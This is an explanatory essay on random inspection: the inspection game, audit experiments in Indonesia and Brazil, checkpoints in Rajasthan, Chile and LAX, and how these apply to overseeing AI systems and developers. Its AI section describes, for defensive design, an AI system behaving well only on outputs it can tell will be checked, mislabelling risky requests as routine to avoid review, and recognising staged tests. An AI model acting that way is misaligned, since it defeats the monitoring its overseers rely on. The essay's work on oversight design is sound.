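Suppose a reviewer has time to examine 40 of the day's 400 payment requests. The reviewer could choose them at random and judge them all by a published rule, such as requiring an invoice and a verified bank account for every payment. Or the reviewer could vary the rule, requiring a verified account on some days but not others. Either way, someone who sends a request without a verified account can't be sure whether it will get through.

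If only the selection is random, an honest sender who follows the rule has no reason to fear a check. If the rule itself varies, the same request might pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, which is unfair, and the sender learns nothing about how to do better. The reviewer also becomes hard to hold to account, because a colleague can't tell whether a strange verdict was a mistake, a favour or that day's rule.

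A reviewer can publish the rule and still keep some methods secret, such as which attachments they will open, just as teachers publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. The reviewer varies what they look at but applies the same standard.

### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied random checks since the 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are suspicious events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes later applications of such models to accounting, insurance and pollution.

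In a simple version, a violator gains *g* if nobody checks and loses *L* if a check catches the violation. If the chance of a check is *p*, the violator can expect

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*.

The expected gain from a violation is zero or less when the chance of a check, *p*, is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*), where *g* is the gain if there is no check and *L* is the loss if there is one. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, a 10% chance of a check is enough.

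The chance of inspection has to meet this threshold in every case, not just on average. Suppose half of all payments go to new suppliers and half to established ones. An inspector checks 10% of all payments, but habitually checks 16% of those to new suppliers and only 4% of those to established ones. A violator who has noticed the habit will use an established supplier, for an expected gain of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 90 = 6. If the inspector instead checked a random 10% of each group, the same number of checks would reduce the expected gain to zero.

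Giving every payment the same chance of inspection is right only when the stakes are equal. If undetected fraud on a large payment gains 30 and getting caught still loses 90, the threshold for large payments is a 25% chance of inspection. With 900 small payments and 100 large ones, the inspector needs 90 checks on the small ones and 25 on the large ones. Spreading those 115 checks evenly would give every payment an 11.5% chance of inspection, and fraud on a large payment would then gain about 16 on average.

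In this game, a random standard also weakens deterrence. Suppose the inspector reverses 20% of verdicts, so that a check punishes 80% of violators and 20% of honest people. Violating is then worth 10 − 80*p* on average, and complying is worth −18*p*, because honest people sometimes lose 90 too. Complying is better only if *p* is at least 16%, so the inspector needs 60% more checks to get the same deterrence.

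### When the violator can see a check happen

Another problem is that people may notice when an inspector with a fixed number of checks has used them all. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe the game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Suppose the inspector can search on only one of two nights, and the smuggler can make one trip, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 90. A smuggler who waits can see whether the inspector searches on the first night. If he does, the second night is safe. If he doesn't, he will search on the second night, so the smuggler will stay at home.

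| Chance of a search on the first night | Value of going on the first night | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 9% (1 in 11) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | −40 | 5 |

Choosing the night by coin toss is a poor policy here, because the smuggler can wait to see whether the first night is searched and expect to gain 5. The inspector does best by saving the search for the second night 10 times out of 11, which reduces the smuggler's expected gain to 0.9. But if the smuggler couldn't tell whether a search had happened, the coin toss would work very well, since a trip on either night would lose 40 on average. An overseer with few checks should therefore try not to reveal when one has taken place.

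### More audits in Indonesia and Brazil

The best-known experiment on audits tested guaranteed audits rather than random ones. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Villages in randomly chosen areas learned before construction began that government auditors were certain to examine their project, whereas the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors would also present their findings at an open village meeting.

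Olken estimated how much money went missing by sending engineers to dig samples from the finished roads, surveying local prices and wages, and comparing the likely cost with what each village had reported. J-PAL, a poverty research centre, reports in its summary *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* that 27.7% of spending was missing without the extra audits and 19.2% with them.

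The villages knew they would be audited, so this result shows the effect of a higher chance of an audit, not of surprise. It also shows that even a guaranteed audit can leave a lot of wrongdoing in place. Olken suggests this may be because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that could prove a crime. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, so some may have switched to a different form of corruption.

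The inspection game can also cover checks that miss some violations. If a check finds a violation with probability *d*, violating has no expected gain when *pd* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). With the earlier numbers, a check that finds only one violation in 20 can't deter anyone, even if it happens every time.

Brazil audits local governments at random, drawing the municipalities in public alongside the national lottery so that anyone can see the choice isn't political. Auditors then examine a random selection of projects in each municipality. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. A municipality's chance of being audited averaged 1.3% per lottery, but over a mayor's term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

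Avis and colleagues found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. Since the lottery had picked both groups, the earlier audit probably caused the difference. An audit of a neighbouring municipality had a similar effect in places with local media, which suggests that mayors were learning how likely an audit was and what it could lead to.

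The lottery is predictable for a municipality that has just been audited, because it is exempt from the next few lotteries (between three and 12, as the rule has changed over time). Its mayor knows it won't be selected during that period. The corruption figures come from audits, so they can't show whether mayors take advantage of the exemption.

Another Brazilian experiment tested the threat of a random audit more directly. In May 2009, the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, estimate that the announcement raised the annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points. This effect is at least as large as that of audits in Indonesia that were certain to happen, although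 the two studies measured corruption differently and the penalties may not have been comparable. Even a moderate risk of an audit can evidently deter some officials.

### Predictable and unpredictable checks

Unlike these audit studies, an experiment on drink-driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan compared random checks with the same checks on a predictable schedule. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) randomly assigned police stations to different kinds of checkpoint. Some stations always used the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others moved their checkpoints at random among the three most promising roads, and a control group set up none.

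Night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. The paper's abstract gives these figures for the rotating checkpoints, while its introduction gives them for all stations with checkpoints and adds that the benefit came mainly from the rotating ones. In both accounts, the fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. They were on the roads where police had expected to catch the most drunk drivers, but after two weeks the fixed checkpoints were catching slightly fewer per night than the rotating ones, apparently because drivers had learned to take another route.

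However, Duflo and colleagues point out that if drivers learn slowly, police should concentrate on the worst road until the drivers notice, rather than rotate at random. Their model suggests that drivers in Rajasthan learned quickly, often from a single encounter with a checkpoint. An AI system that has trained on records of past checks may need no encounters, which strengthens the case for randomising.

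*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment in Chile that randomly varied how inspectors visited vendors who sold fish illegally. Undercover shoppers checked whether the sales continued. Visits on a predictable schedule were less effective. So were very frequent visits, because they gave vendors more chances to learn how to avoid fines. Raising the chance of a check can therefore backfire if each check reveals something about how the inspectors work.

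Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a computer to randomise their checkpoints since August 2007, and their dog patrols since that November. Before then, the police followed a fixed, repeating sequence of checkpoints, so an attacker who watched long enough could work out which one would be open on a given day (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the program that replaced this sequence and explains that asking staff to invent random schedules would not have solved the problem, because people fall into patterns.

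The program gives more important targets a higher chance of protection. In one of Pita and colleagues' examples, police can cover two of three roads, and the third road matters much less. The program might cover the two important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Each important road then has a checkpoint 85% of the time and the minor road 30% of the time, so no road is certain to be unguarded.

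Police can override the schedule, for example if they have a tip about a particular road. The program warns them if an override conflicts strongly with its calculated probabilities, since frequent overrides could reintroduce human habits.

In Pita and colleagues' calculations, three dog teams with weighted schedules protected the airport better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. But this result depends on assumed values for each target and on attackers behaving as the model predicts. The evidence from the airport itself is weak. Seven stops in January 2009 found firearms, but nobody knows how many would have under the old schedule. Taylor and colleagues note that measuring deterrence directly is generally impossible, because it would require counting attacks that didn't happen.

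The program doesn't need to be secret. It assumes that attackers can observe the police for months and learn the probability for each road, but they still can't know what the next draw will be.

### Applying the inspection game to AI systems

In the inspection game, a 10% chance of a check deters a violator only if the violator responds to penalties and the check finds the fault. The overseer must also be able to tolerate the violations that go unchecked, and must keep anyone else from seeing or influencing the random draw. For an AI system, protecting the draw is probably the easiest of these conditions to meet, and finding the fault is the most doubtful.

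A penalty can work during training even if the system doesn't fear it, because training makes behaviour less common if it scores worse on average than the alternatives. If a violation scores 10 when nobody checks and −90 when a check finds it, while honest work scores zero, the threshold is again 10%. But this holds only if the system can't tell which outputs will be checked. If it can, training will reward it for behaving well on those and violating on the rest.

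Penalties are less reliable after training. A model in use doesn't learn from a penalty unless its developers retrain it, although information about checks might affect its behavior. If the model can try again after a rejection, *L* is zero, and the threshold rises to 100%.

Whether a check finds a fault depends on the work. A reviewer can easily see that a payment has no invoice, but may miss an error in a long technical report. In an earlier example, reviewers approved 90% of convincing reports that contained a hidden error, so a check found only one error in ten. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, reviewers would have to check every report just to reach the threshold.

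Random selection can help by giving reviewers more time for each request. A reviewer who reads 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, but one who draws 80 at random has six minutes. If the extra time raises the chance of spotting a violation in a request they read from 10% to 75%, the overall chance of catching any given violation rises from 10% to 15%, even though 320 requests go unread. Checking fewer requests is worthwhile only if the chance of spotting a violation rises by a larger factor than the number of checks falls.

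Even so, most violations would get through. This is tolerable if each does little harm and the system repeats them. If each violation has a 10% chance of being thoroughly checked, a system that commits 50 has a 99.5% chance of being caught at least once. Catching one is also more useful than it would be with people, because copies of a model tend to share its faults and the developers can correct them all. However, a system that needs only one violation to cause a disaster has a 90% chance of avoiding a thorough check. Overseers should therefore check every irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and use random inspection for routine work.

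An overseer can keep the random draw secret by choosing what to examine only after the system has finished its work, so that there is no draw for the system to discover while it is working. The random-number generator should also be out of the system's reach. Checking real work avoids relying on staged tests, which models may recognise.

A system might still influence its chance of being checked if that chance depends on information it supplies. For example, if high-risk requests get more checks and the system labels its own requests, it could label a risky one as routine. A person or separate software should assign the labels, and the overseer should sometimes randomly check requests in the lowest-risk group too.

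### Unannounced audits of AI developers

Companies that develop AI systems resemble the officials in the audit studies more than the AI systems do. They have money and reputations to lose, and they can change their behaviour when the risk of an audit rises. But the penalty has to be large compared with what a company gains by breaking a rule. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping a required safety test. If being caught costs it those savings plus $10 million, a regulator would need an 83% chance of catching it to remove the incentive. If being caught costs it the savings plus $450 million, a 10% chance is enough.

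Few companies develop the most advanced models, so a regulator could audit all of them every year and would gain little from choosing among them at random. Random selection would be more useful inside each company, much as Brazil's auditors examine randomly chosen projects. Auditors could randomly select a few training runs, safety tests or incident reports and examine them in depth. This works only if they select from a complete list. If a company leaves an internal model off the list, that model can't be selected, so auditors would need an independent way to find omissions, such as comparing the list with records of computer use.

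Surprise matters most when inspecting things a company can change quickly. With a week's notice, staff could tighten access to a model or finish paperwork they had neglected. Notice matters much less for records nobody can alter, such as logs stored with an outside party. Unannounced visits also interrupt work and give outsiders access to valuable secrets at short notice. A regulator could reduce these problems by agreeing on the security rules for visits in advance and keeping only the date and the sample secret.

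The standards should be public, so that a developer knows what to do and can appeal against a mistaken finding. But auditors should change some of their methods from visit to visit, because developers could learn to avoid the usual checks, as the fish vendors did. A regulator should also avoid copying Brazil's exemption, so that a company that has just had an audit still has a small chance of another one the next month.
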